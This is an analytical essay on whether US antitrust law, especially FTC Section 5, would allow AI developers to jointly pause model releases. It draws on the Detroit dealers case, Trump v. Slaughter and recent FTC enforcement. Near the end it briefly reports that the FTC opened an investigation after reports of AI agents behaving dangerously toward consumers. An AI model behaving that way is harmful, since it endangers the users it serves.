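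In 1989, the FTC found a violation of Section 5. It banned the dealers from agreeing on their hours, discussing them with one another or urging other dealers to adopt particular hours. It also required their associations to keep transcripts of business meetings for five years and expel members who broke the ban on discussing hours.

Oliver also thought a ban would not be enough, because a dealer who reopened alone might face reprisals. The FTC therefore ordered every dealer in the case to stay open for at least 64 hours a week for one year. Its lawyers had wanted to specify Saturdays and an extra evening, but the Commission let each dealer choose which hours to open. It based the 64-hour minimum on Cincinnati, Cleveland, St. Louis and Chicago, where average weekly hours ranged from about 60 to 68.

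### How the 64-hour rule fared in court

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan and three other states, upheld the ban on agreeing about hours. It did not strike down the 64-hour rule, but sent it back to the FTC and suggested a more flexible alternative. Judge Wellford (1992) wrote in *In Re Detroit Auto Dealers Association, Inc., et al* that the rule was intrusive, and questioned whether it was reasonably related to what the dealers had done wrong. Judge Ryan dissented on this point because he thought the FTC had chosen a sensible figure from cities where dealers competed freely, and the majority had not found any error in it.

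In June 1995 the FTC ordered the dealers who were still fighting the case to open either for 64 hours a week or for an average of ten and a half hours on weekdays plus eight on Saturdays. The Sixth Circuit suspended the hours requirement in March 1996. That May, in its second *In Re Detroit Auto Dealers Association, Inc* decision, it told the FTC to reconsider the whole order because most of the other dealers had settled and were opening on Saturdays, and the violence had ended.

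The last 11 dealerships then settled too. The FTC shortened their year of compulsory hours to the time they had already completed and kept the ban on agreeing about hours. The case had lasted more than 12 years.

The FTC can therefore cite Detroit, in which it ordered competitors to restore output and no court held that it lacked the power. The developers can cite the appeals court's doubts and point out that the ban on the agreement survived but the hours requirement did not last.

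### Whether an order could make a lab resume work

The FTC can end a promise between developers much more easily than it can force them to release anything. If it orders Alder and Birch to stop carrying out their contract, neither company owes the other a pause, and neither may punish the other for restarting. Alder can resume training immediately. If Birch thinks its own model is dangerous, it can still withhold it without violating the order.

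An order to release a model would be much harder to defend than the 64-hour rule. Opening a showroom on Saturday is routine and safe. The FTC could also see what competition produced in other cities, but it would have no similar comparison to show how fast Alder should train a model or when the model would have been ready. If Alder released a model under protest and someone used it in an attack, the victims might sue Alder, and the FTC would have helped cause the harm.

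The reason for the 64-hour rule does not fit most AI pauses either. The FTC thought dealers would be too frightened to reopen one at a time, but AI developers who had paused against their commercial interests would have a strong reason to restart once they were free to. If none did, that would be some evidence that they had believed in the danger all along.

The FTC could more plausibly require steps that restore each company's freedom to choose. It could make Alder and Birch tell their customers that the agreement is over. It could also require a shared evaluator to send each developer only its own results and let that developer decide how to respond.

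Alder and Birch would have to be careful if they both stayed paused after the order. In the Detroit case, the FTC said that if it saw dealers keeping uniform hours, it could investigate whether they had a secret agreement. It would be just as suspicious of two developers that recently had a contract. Each developer would need its own test results and its own reasons for waiting, and it would be unwise for both to restart on the date set in the old contract.

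### What an FTC case means for private suits

Customers cannot sue under Section 5, so even if the FTC won, they would have to bring their own case under the Sherman Act to claim damages.

The Clayton Act limits how much the FTC's work can help customers who sue. Under a rule called collateral estoppel, a party that has fully litigated an issue and lost normally cannot argue it again against someone else. But in private antitrust cases, the Clayton Act forbids courts to apply this rule to the FTC's findings. If the FTC found that Alder and Birch had an illegal agreement, the two companies could still deny it when a customer sued. Courts have not fully settled whether the customer could use the FTC's decision as evidence that the companies would have to rebut.

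An FTC case would still help customers in other ways. The Detroit hearings produced more than 5,000 pages of testimony and almost 4,000 exhibits, and a plaintiff's lawyers could use a similar record to work out which documents to ask for and whom to question. Government antitrust cases also pause the four-year deadline for private suits. The Supreme Court applied that rule to an FTC merger case in 1965, and lower courts have extended it to Section 5.

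The financial risk depends on the kind of pause. A signed pause probably violates the Sherman Act, so a business that proved it had overpaid by $2 million for an outdated model could recover $6 million. The subscribers who sued over the September exchange are seeking money under the same statute. A public offer to pause that no rival has accepted normally falls outside the Act, which leaves little basis for damages under federal law. But some state laws are broader, including the Massachusetts law under which a customer sued U-Haul in *Liu v. Amerco*.

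Private plaintiffs would also struggle to quantify their losses, whereas the FTC can ban an agreement without calculating what it cost anyone. In the Detroit case, Oliver cited a Tennessee decision in which the court thought the harm from restricted business hours too small and speculative for damages, but still held that the restriction affected competition. A court might reach the same result if nobody could say what an unreleased model would have been worth.

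### Whether an order is a mild sanction

On one view, developers have little to fear from the FTC, because a first violation costs them only legal fees. They could start a pause, defend it in good faith and end it when ordered to. The Detroit case lasted many times longer than a pause of a few months. A company that seriously feared a catastrophe might think the legal fees worth paying for even a short delay.

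The opposite view is that the order itself is the real loss. Developers want a joint pause because each needs to know that the others will stop too, and the order would remove that assurance. Alder could still pause alone, but it could have done that before it spoke to Birch. A preliminary injunction could end the agreement when the companies needed it most, with both closest to building something dangerous. The order would then stop them from making another agreement for years, even if the danger grew.

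The second view is more persuasive for a long signed pause. Companies that had already accepted large commercial losses would care less about damages than about a ban on the only arrangement they thought would work. The order might also lead other developers to avoid safety talks that it did not cover.

The first view fits a short pause better, since the FTC might not act before the pause ended. But the developers would then have to worry about private plaintiffs, who can sue long after a pause ends and seek three times their losses.

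An order would cost a developer that has only made a public offer little money, but it would severely limit what the developer could say. Alder could still warn the public and ask Congress for a law, but it could no longer tell its rivals that it would stop if they did. It might need to make that offer if the government ever failed to act.

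## Who decides whether a case is brought and whether it stands

The FTC's commissioners decide whether to bring a case over a joint pause. Since June 2026 the President has been able to dismiss any of them at will, so the White House can in practice have a case opened or dropped. Federal judges decide whether a case stands, but they cannot make the FTC bring one. Only the FTC can bring a standalone Section 5 claim.

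### From the first demand to the last appeal

Suppose the FTC suspects that Alder and Birch have agreed to hold back their models. Its staff can ask for documents, but they can compel an answer only if the Commission has passed a resolution authorising the investigation and a commissioner signs each demand. In November 2023 the Commission passed a ten-year resolution for investigations of products and services that use AI. If that resolution is still in force and covers a pause, staff would need only one commissioner's signature on each demand.

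Alder can ask the Commission to withdraw or narrow a demand. If the Commission refuses and Alder still does not comply, the FTC must ask a federal district judge to enforce the demand, and judges usually do. In *Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Alder would therefore probably have to hand over its messages with Birch long before any judge considered whether the pause was legal.

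After investigating, the staff recommend a complaint, a settlement or no action. The commissioners then vote, and a complaint needs a majority of those taking part. They need only "reason to believe" that the companies broke the law, and a company cannot go straight to court to dispute that. In 1973 the FTC charged eight large oil companies. One of them, Standard Oil of California, argued that the agency had given in to political pressure over that year's petrol shortages. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the company had to go through the FTC's hearing first.

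If Alder and Birch settle, the commissioners approve the terms and no judge reviews them. If they fight, the staff argue the case before an administrative law judge, who works for the FTC but not for the team bringing the case. The trial normally starts about eight months after the complaint. The judge hears the witnesses and writes a decision, but the commissioners, who voted to bring the case, also decide who wins it and can disagree with the judge about the facts, the law or both.

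The companies then have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to set the order aside. They can choose any circuit where they do business, which for a large AI developer means almost any of them. The Ninth and Second Circuits would be attractive because judges there have to follow *Boise Cascade* and *Ethyl*. The appeals court must accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, but it decides questions of law itself. Unless the Commission or a court suspends the order, the companies may have to obey it while they appeal. Whoever loses can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

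### When the FTC can start in a district court

The commissioners can also skip the in-house hearing and ask a federal district judge for a permanent injunction under Section 13(b), which allows this in "proper cases". They did so against Amazon. The FTC needs a district judge to suspend a pause while an in-house case runs.

The choice between federal court and an in-house trial matters a great deal for a standalone claim. In court, an independent judge finds the facts, and the commissioners who voted to sue have no say in the ruling. Suppose the FTC's case depends on how good Alder's unreleased model would have been. A district judge might find the evidence too speculative and dismiss the case. If the commissioners found the same evidence convincing after an in-house trial, an appeals court would have to give their finding considerable deference. The FTC therefore has a reason to keep a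 novel case in-house, unless it urgently needs an injunction.

### The firings of March 2025

Congress tried to give the commissioners some independence from the President. The statute provides for five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. It let the President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

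When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. He made Ferguson chairman, and Khan left a few weeks later, so each party had two members. In March he fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of neglect or malfeasance. The letter to Slaughter called her service "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn.

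Both sued. Bedoya later resigned, but Slaughter won in the district court, which ordered the government to reinstate her. The judge relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same statute. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative he did not want at the FTC during the New Deal, without giving any of the reasons the statute allowed. Humphrey died before the dispute was over, but his estate won his unpaid salary. The Court reasoned that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court, and so did not exercise the President's executive power.

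An appeals court refused to suspend Slaughter's reinstatement because the Supreme Court had already answered the question. The Supreme Court then suspended the reinstatement and took the case itself.

### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for the President by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). His argument was roughly this:

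1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the President.
2. The President needs officials to help, and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them.
3. The First Congress accepted this in 1789. When it created the first departments, it treated the power to remove their heads as the President's own.
4. The FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in court.
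5. The President must therefore be able to remove its commissioners at will.

Roberts wrote that later decisions had rejected the 1935 description of the FTC, and that Slaughter did not defend it. The Court overruled anything that was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

The majority left open whether Congress may protect some other officials from removal, such as Tax Court judges. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

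Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution does not mention a presidential power to remove officials. Congress had protected members of similar commissions from at-will removal since 1887, when it created one to regulate the railroads, and Presidents of both parties had accepted this. In her view, that practice and a 90-year-old precedent about the FTC itself should have made the case easy.

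She also argued that the FTC's other safeguards depend on the one the Court struck down. Without it, a President can get around the limit on members from one party by firing everyone from the other, and can end a seven-year term at any time. She cited the current FTC as an example.

Roberts replied that if Congress could protect the FTC's commissioners, it could also take the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department out of the President's control. Sotomayor thought this unlikely because it had not happened in 90 years under the old rule. She added that Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC because they chose its chair and shaped its budget.

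### How the President can open or stop a case

The commissioners must still vote to file an FTC complaint, and the President cannot file one. But the ruling lets the President immediately fire a commissioner who votes against the President's wishes.

Presidents already had other ways to pressure the agency. The FTC Act lets the President direct it to investigate alleged antitrust violations and report the facts. A February 2025 executive order also told officials, including those at the FTC, to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. Under *Humphrey's Executor*, a commissioner could have resisted and stayed in office.

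The Commission now has two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. A complaint needs both votes, so the President could stop a case against AI labs by persuading either one to vote against it. If he wanted a case and only one of them agreed, he could fire the other. The FTC's rules base a quorum on the number of members in office, so the remaining commissioner could probably approve the complaint alone.

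A third member, also a Republican, may join them soon. In November Trump nominated Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection work (Appel, 2026, *FTC's Mufarrige nominated to be commissioner*). His Senate hearing was due on December 1, and the administration wanted its nominees confirmed before Democrats take control of Congress in January (Godoy, 2026, *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*). The full Senate does not appear to have voted yet. Trump withdrew an earlier nominee, the businessman David MacNeil, in November.

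With three commissioners, two votes would be enough to issue a complaint. Republicans could not take the other two seats, but the President does not have to fill them. A Democratic Senate could reject his nominees, but it could not put a Democrat on the Commission unless he nominated one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could instead require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before an agency like the FTC can act, though the President could veto such a bill.

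New commissioners could drop an old case even before the ruling. In January 2025, days before Trump took office, Khan's majority sued PepsiCo, alleging that it gave one large retailer better terms than that retailer's competitors. Ferguson's Commission dropped the case that May but has continued the Amazon case, which also began under Khan. Since the ruling, a President no longer has to wait for a seat to become vacant.

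A President could use this power to tell the FTC to leave Alder and Birch alone if they were on good terms with the White House, or to demand a case against them if he thought their pause was helping China catch up.

The President's control is greatest over standalone Section 5 claims. Customers and state attorneys general could still challenge a signed pause under the Sherman Act, even if the White House objected. But if the President stopped the FTC from challenging a parallel pause or an offer that nobody had accepted, there would usually be no federal antitrust case. Courts would not step in either, because they have presumed since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

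### *Loper Bright* and the meaning of "unfair"

Judges can still protect companies from the cases the FTC does bring. In *Loper Bright* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a federal rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. The statute was unclear about who should pay. For 40 years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to work out the best reading for themselves. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the law.

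The FTC's view of Section 5 has changed sharply since 2015. Now that a President can replace the commissioners to change it again, judges have less reason to treat the current view as settled expert opinion.

*Loper Bright* may matter less for Section 5 than for other statutes, because the courts had never fully left its interpretation to the FTC. The Supreme Court wrote in *Gratz* that "it is for the courts, not the commission" to decide what counts as an unfair method of competition. In the 1986 dentists' case, it again said judges decide the question, but that they should give the FTC's judgment some deference. The FTC would rely on that deference and on the Court's remark in *Loper Bright* that Congress sometimes leaves an agency discretion.

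The level of deference matters most in a standalone case, where the meaning of "unfair" could be the main issue. If Alder had paused on its own, the FTC would have to convince the judges on appeal that its reading of Section 5 was right, not just reasonable.

*Loper Bright* did not change how courts treat an agency's findings of fact, so the FTC has an incentive to turn a legal dispute into a factual one. It might find, for instance, that Alder paused to protect its sales and that the safety explanation was a pretext. That finding would be harder to overturn on appeal than a new definition of "unfair".

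### *Axon* and early challenges to the FTC's hearings

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, bought a rival camera maker in 2018. When the FTC prepared to challenge the deal in-house, Axon sued the agency in federal court. It objected that the FTC acts as both prosecutor and judge, and claimed that the agency had not lost a case in its own tribunal for 25 years. It also argued that administrative law judges have too much protection from removal.

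Lower courts told Axon to go through the hearing first. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because a company that has to appear before an unconstitutional tribunal suffers a harm that a later appeal cannot undo. The Court did not decide whether the FTC's hearings were unconstitutional. The FTC dropped its case against Axon later that year.

Alder could therefore ask a district judge to stop an FTC hearing soon after it began, but only by challenging the tribunal itself. It would have to argue that a parallel pause is lawful under Section 5 at the hearing and on appeal, as Standard Oil of California did. An early challenge could still help Alder in a standalone case, because it might delay the hearing for years and the FTC might decide that an untested claim was not worth pursuing.

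*Slaughter* has changed the arguments Alder could make. Axon complained in part that two layers of protection separated the FTC's administrative law judges from the President, because he could not freely remove the commissioners and they could not freely remove the judges. *Slaughter* removed the first layer, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also have implications for the second.

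The objection that the FTC is both prosecutor and judge may have become stronger. Suppose a President publicly demanded a case against Alder. The commissioners who heard it would know that he could fire them if Alder won. In *Myers* (1926), the main precedent behind *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court suggested that a President should not control an official's decision in a particular hearing, but could dismiss the official for it afterwards. Alder could argue that commissioners in that position are not impartial. The argument would still be hard to win, because courts have long allowed agencies to investigate a case and then judge it.

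Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote in a separate opinion that agencies can still judge disputes in-house, but now under White House control. He asked the Court to go further and enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking power Congress may give an agency.

A developer facing a standalone Section 5 claim could argue that, since *Slaughter*, "unfair methods of competition" is too vague to be constitutional. In *Schechter Poultry* (1935), decided on the same day as *Humphrey's Executor*, the Supreme Court struck down a New Deal law that let the President approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries. The Court distinguished the similar wording of Section 5 partly because a body resembling a court applied it, after a hearing and on evidence. After *Slaughter*, the FTC looks less like a court. The argument would still be a long shot, because the Court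 has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935 and rejected another such challenge in 2025.

The FTC could avoid most objections to its hearings by suing in a district court, but it would then lose the advantage of finding the facts itself.

### Clearer accountability or political favor

Roberts thought *Slaughter* would make government more accountable. When officials use power badly, he wrote, the people should know "whom to blame". He also argued that independent agencies were never free of politics, since they often answered to Congress instead of the President. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, similarly emphasises that these officials remain accountable to the President only if he can remove them. On this view, whether AI labs may pause together is too important a decision for five unelected commissioners. If the FTC broke up a pause and a disaster followed,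 voters could hold the President responsible.

Sotomayor feared that Presidents would use agencies to go after "political enemies" and do favors for allies. Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of this worry. He pointed out that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation but not action by several at once. As an example of how agencies already behaved, he cited the head of the Federal Communications Commission, who had hinted at action against broadcasters because of a late-night host's remarks.

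The FTC's conduct since the ruling gives this view some support. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that within days of the ruling, the agency issued a policy statement on AI that closely followed the administration's agenda. This does not prove the White House dictated the statement, because Ferguson may simply agree with the President who made him chairman.

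The accountability argument is stronger for cases the FTC brings than for those it drops. A suit against two leading AI labs would be widely reported, and voters would know whose appointees had approved it. But FTC investigations are usually confidential, so voters might never learn that the President had ended one as a favor.

Political favor is also harder to detect in a standalone case. If the FTC ignored an open price-fixing agreement, lawyers could point to settled law and ask why. The law on parallel pauses is uncertain enough that the commissioners could give a respectable reason for suing or for doing nothing. Gibson Dunn expects agency policy to become more volatile from one President to the next. Alder and Birch could therefore make the same announcement under two Presidents and face a complaint under only one.

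## How recent FTC leaders have used Section 5 and what they say about AI pauses

Lina Khan, Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador have each supported Section 5 cases that go beyond the Sherman Act. Khan chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, Ferguson succeeded her, and Meador is the only other sitting commissioner. None of them appears to have said publicly whether a joint AI pause would be illegal. Ferguson came closest in September 2026, when he said people should distrust AI companies that ask for an antitrust exemption. Under Ferguson the FTC has also acted against agreements that competitors made for reasons other than price, and those actions are a better guide to how it would treat a pause.

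### Khan's noncompete cases

A noncompete clause stops workers from joining or starting a rival business for some time after they leave a job. In January 2023, less than two months after the FTC adopted the 2022 policy statement, Khan's majority brought the agency's first Section 5 cases against such clauses.

One target was Prudential Security, a Michigan company whose guards typically earned close to the minimum wage. Its contracts barred them from working for a competitor within 100 miles for two years, with a $100,000 penalty for breaking the ban. The FTC also charged O-I Glass and Ardagh, two makers of bottles and jars that had imposed noncompetes on more than 1,700 workers between them. The FTC argued that the clauses made it harder for new competitors to hire in an industry that had few manufacturers and needed specialised staff. All three companies settled and gave up the clauses.

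The FTC did not allege that the employers had agreed with one another. Christine Wilson dissented, partly because she saw no evidence that Prudential's clause had harmed competition. Khan's majority condemned the restriction for the harm it tended to cause, as the 2022 statement had said it could. That approach could help the FTC challenge a parallel pause, but the noncompete cases are weak precedents for it. Prudential used a contract to restrict workers with little bargaining power, while a developer that stops training on its own restricts no one else.

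In April 2024 Khan went further and issued a rule banning nearly all noncompetes, which the FTC estimated bound about 30 million workers. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against it. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, ruling that Congress had not given the FTC power to make binding rules about unfair methods of competition. If other courts agree, the FTC could not ban joint AI pauses by rule and would have to challenge them one at a time.

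### Khan on AI self-regulation

As chair, Khan argued that companies with a worthy purpose must still follow antitrust law. She wrote in the Wall Street Journal in December 2022 that companies could not save an illegal merger by promising social or environmental benefits. A few months later she said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books" and included unfair methods of competition among the things the FTC would pursue.

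Since leaving office, Khan has been just as sceptical of the AI companies' promises. On October 4, 2026, five days after the White House accord, she told ABC News that social media companies had also offered to police themselves a decade earlier, and that this had led to "innumerable harms". She said it would be "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook" with advanced AI. She wanted Congress to legislate instead, as it had for railroads, medicines and nuclear power.

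Khan worried that companies would restrain themselves too little under the accord. That is not an antitrust objection, since an antitrust case against a pause would accuse them of the opposite. She did not discuss an agreement to slow down, but someone who distrusts self-regulation and wants Congress to set the rules could easily support a mandatory pause and still oppose a private one.

### Ferguson and the pet cremation workers

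The FTC continued to challenge noncompetes under Ferguson. In September 2025 it stopped defending Khan's noncompete rule in court, but in the same week it charged Gateway Services, a large pet cremation company, under Section 5. Gateway had barred almost all its employees, including hourly workers, from working in pet cremation anywhere in the United States for a year after they left. Gateway settled and released about 1,800 people from their noncompetes.

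The FTC argued that the noncompete clauses limited workers' options and lowered their wages. The law firm Axinn's *The Curtain Rises Again On FTC Act Section 5* (2026) notes that the agency did not allege collusion or unusual power over the labour market. Ferguson said the loss of the noncompete rule did not prevent the FTC from doing "what it should have been doing all along", by which he meant bringing cases against companies that misuse noncompetes. He objected more to Khan's method than to her view of what Section 5 covers.

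The current FTC has also continued a case that Khan's Commission began in 2024 against three pharmacy benefit managers, companies that run drug coverage for insurers and employers. The FTC accused them of favouring drugs with high list prices and large rebates at patients' expense. Using the language of the 2022 policy statement, it called the conduct "coercive, exploitative and restrictive", but it did not allege collusion or a monopoly. In early 2026 one of the three, Express Scripts, settled and agreed to change its pricing.

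Lawyers read this record differently. Axinn thinks both parties are now comfortable with standalone claims and that companies should expect more of them. The law firm Proskauer thinks the FTC is choosing theories that fit "a more restrained conception of FTC authority". These readings are compatible, because Ferguson's FTC has been more selective than Khan's but has not gone back to the cautious policy of 2015. Its standalone cases have mostly ended in settlements, so appeals courts have had no chance to decide whether *Ethyl* rules them out.

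In his March 2026 speech, Ferguson urged enforcers to make more use of consumer protection law, which he considers simpler, cheaper and better at getting money back than antitrust law. He called price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation "straight forward" antitrust violations. In other antitrust cases, he said, determining whether competition has suffered involves "almost unparalleled complexity", and experts can cost tens of millions of dollars. He also cited the contrast between the 2015 and 2022 policy statements as a sign that the meaning of "unfair" is unsettled. A signed pause resembles the simple cases because it limits output, but a parallel pause would involve most of the difficulties he wants to avoid.

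### Ferguson's suspicion of an AI exemption

On September 15, 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Ferguson spoke at Georgetown University. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he did not name Anthropic. He said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He said regulation would create barriers to entry that protect the leading companies from challengers, and that if they also get an exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious".

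Ferguson's concern makes economic sense. Suppose Alder and Birch persuade Congress to require safety tests that cost $200 million for each model. They can afford the tests, but a small new competitor may not. If the law also lets Alder and Birch agree on how fast to release models, customers could lose both that competitor and the rivalry between Alder and Birch.

But a company that sincerely feared a catastrophe might also ask for binding rules, because voluntary promises are fragile, and for an exemption, because the rules could take years to arrive. In his essay, Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, which would help Anthropic's market position less than permission to fix a common release schedule. Ferguson, as Godoy reports his remarks, did not distinguish between such a waiver and that broader permission.

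Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, and he noted that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Asking for an exemption is lawful lobbying, so Ferguson could be deeply suspicious of the request and still have no violation to charge. His suspicion would matter more if the companies made a deal without an exemption, because the FTC would then have to decide whether their safety reasons were a pretext.

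The administration took a similar position in October. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" here means that the companies wanted the exemption to protect their lead from competitors. By contrast, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that some senators had tried to attach such an exemption to defense legislation.

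The White House had hosted the signing of the accord only weeks earlier, so the administration does not oppose every joint safety commitment. The accord covered internal controls and auditors, while the exemption was for a slowdown. The administration seems willing to let the companies regulate themselves as long as they do not agree to slow down.

Ferguson also does not want the FTC to supervise AI safety. He told the Senate Commerce Committee in April that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). This might make him reluctant to judge whether a particular pause was justified, but he could still challenge one, since under the per se rule the FTC would not have to consider the safety reasons.

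### Meador's plan for standalone claims

Meador wants the FTC to use Section 5 more. He made the case in a speech on September 14, 2026, the day before Ferguson's remarks. Keith (2026), in *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*, reports his argument, which ran roughly as follows:

1. For years the FTC put too much effort into defending its independence from the President, which the Supreme Court has now ended.
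2. It neglected Section 5, the power that sets it apart, and its competition work came to resemble the Justice Department's.
3. Its leaders preferred cases with "comparatively clear paths to victory" to difficult new ones.
4. As a result, companies and courts still lack clear guidance on when a competitive practice violates Section 5.
5. The FTC should therefore bring cases about new market practices and let the decisions produce clearer rules.

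Meador also accused Khan of "subordinating its mission to her own ambitions". This is a little awkward for his argument, because Khan brought the kind of novel Section 5 cases that he says the FTC neglected. His quarrel seems to be with her priorities and how she ran the agency. Like Ferguson, he prefers cases to rules. A year earlier, he said that competition rules could not keep up with changing markets, as Marx (2025) reports in *Competition rulemaking generally not needed or effective, US FTC's Meador says*.

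The fifth step is the weakest part of the plan. A case produces a clear rule only if somebody litigates it to a decision, and companies usually settle standalone claims. Other companies can learn from a settlement what the FTC dislikes, but not whether the law forbids it. If the FTC chose a public offer to pause as its test case, Alder would have to litigate for years to get everyone else an answer.

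Meador has not said that an AI pause would make a good case. According to MLex, he said at an event in Washington that companies may dominate a market by having better products, and that problems arise from "collusive or exclusionary conduct". An offer to restrict output fits that description better than a company's own decision to wait. In Law360's *Parsing The Latest Signals On FTC Section 5 Enforcement*, lawyers from Axinn expect the FTC to look beyond traditional violations in areas including technology.

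Meador's speech suggested another way for the FTC to deal with joint pauses. Section 6 of the FTC Act lets the agency study an industry, compel companies to provide information and publish what it finds. Meador said that such work helped bring about at least 15 acts of Congress between 1918 and 1998. The FTC could use Section 6 to find out how AI developers coordinate on safety and which agreements delay products. A study could give Congress the facts to write a narrow exemption, but it could also give the FTC evidence for a lawsuit.

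### The Clean Truck Partnership

In July 2023 the largest truck and engine makers in the United States and their trade association signed an agreement with California's air pollution regulator. California promised to relax some of its near-term limits on nitrogen oxides and to give the companies at least four years' notice of new requirements. The manufacturers promised to follow California's truck rules, including targets for zero-emission sales, even if someone else challenged the state's power to impose them.

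The manufacturers had promised to obey California's rules even if the state lost the authority to enforce them. That promise became important in June 2025, when Congress and President Trump revoked the federal approvals the state needed to enforce several of the rules. Four of the manufacturers, Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo, sued California in August.

The FTC had been investigating the partnership as a possible agreement between competitors to limit output. A day after the companies sued California, the FTC announced that the four manufacturers and the association had told it they regarded the agreement as unenforceable and would stay out of similar deals. The FTC then closed its investigation without filing a complaint, so no judge considered the theory. At the April hearing that Lima-Strong transcribed, Ferguson said the FTC had "forced" the manufacturers to abandon an agreement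 that would have raised the cost of shipping.

"Forced" may be too strong, since the manufacturers were already in court trying to escape California's rules. Some AI developers might also welcome an FTC order releasing them from a pause they had come to regret.

The Justice Department obtained less in a similar matter. In 2019 it investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they accepted emissions terms from California, then closed the case in early 2020 without taking action. These two episodes do not settle whether companies break the law when they accept the same terms from a state.

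Like the truck makers, developers who signed a pause would be competitors promising to supply less of a product that customers want. They would do it to prevent harm to the public, and they would bind themselves to go beyond what the law requires. Alder and Birch would be worse off than the truck makers in one respect, because their contract would be only with each other. The truck makers' agreement was with a state agency, and the FTC still objected to it.

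The labs might be better off than the truck manufacturers in another respect. The truck targets would have lasted for many years, and they applied to every manufacturer whether or not a particular truck had failed a test. A 90-day hold on a model that has failed a test is much narrower.

The truck matter is most relevant to state lawmakers' September 2026 request that frontier labs set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. If the labs accepted common limits at a state's request, with no law requiring them to, they would be in much the same position as the truck makers.

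### The advertising agencies

Advertisers do not want their brands to appear next to violent or hateful material, and in 2019 they set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media to develop common standards for "brand safety". Critics, many of them conservatives, said the industry used such standards to deny money to certain publishers. The group closed in 2024 after the social media company X sued its parent organisation.

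The FTC took up the issue in June 2025, when Omnicom wanted to buy Interpublic, another of the world's largest advertising groups, for about $13.5 billion. The FTC alleged that advertising agencies had coordinated to keep advertisements away from certain publishers, and that the merger would make coordination easier by leaving fewer large agencies. A news site refused by one agency can look for clients of another, but it may have no alternative if all the large agencies refuse together.

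The FTC let the merger proceed on conditions. Omnicom may not agree with others to direct advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views. Its individual clients may still decide where their advertisements appear.

On April 15, 2026, the FTC filed another settlement, with several major advertising firms. Senator Cruz announced it at the hearing that morning and said the firms "had effectively colluded to boycott conservative news sites", according to Lima-Strong. This was closer to an ordinary boycott case, because the alleged wrong was the collusion itself and not a merger that might encourage it. An agreement among competitors not to deal with somebody can be illegal even if each of them could lawfully have refused alone.

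Both matters ended in settlements. Omnicom had a strong reason to accept the FTC's terms, because fighting them could have delayed or prevented its merger. An AI developer that needed approval for a large acquisition might give up a safety agreement for the same reason, even if it thought the agreement was legal.

An audited release condition is the restraint most like the conduct in the advertising matters. The agencies shared a standard for what was unsafe and allegedly refused together to buy advertising from those who fell short of it. Alder and Birch would likewise share a safety standard and jointly refuse to sell models that failed it. Omnicom's order leaves room for individual choice, and so would developers if they shared only the test and each decided for itself whether to sell.

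The comparison is imperfect because the alleged boycott deprived outside publishers of income, whereas developers who follow an audited release condition hold back their own products. It would fit better if Alder and Birch also asked cloud providers to refuse service to developers that had not passed the test. The FTC also brought the advertising matters partly to protect conservative speech, so they show less about its attitude to safety standards in general.

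### The investigation of AI labs

On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, news broke that the FTC was investigating AI companies, though not over a pause. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the agency wanted to gauge the risks that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic posed to consumers, after reports of AI agents behaving dangerously. The FTC told reporters that it was looking for deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News. Both fall under the consumer protection half of Section 5 and fit the preference Ferguson had expressed in March.

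Khan told ABC that people should take reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt" because Ferguson had made clear that the President decides what the agency does.

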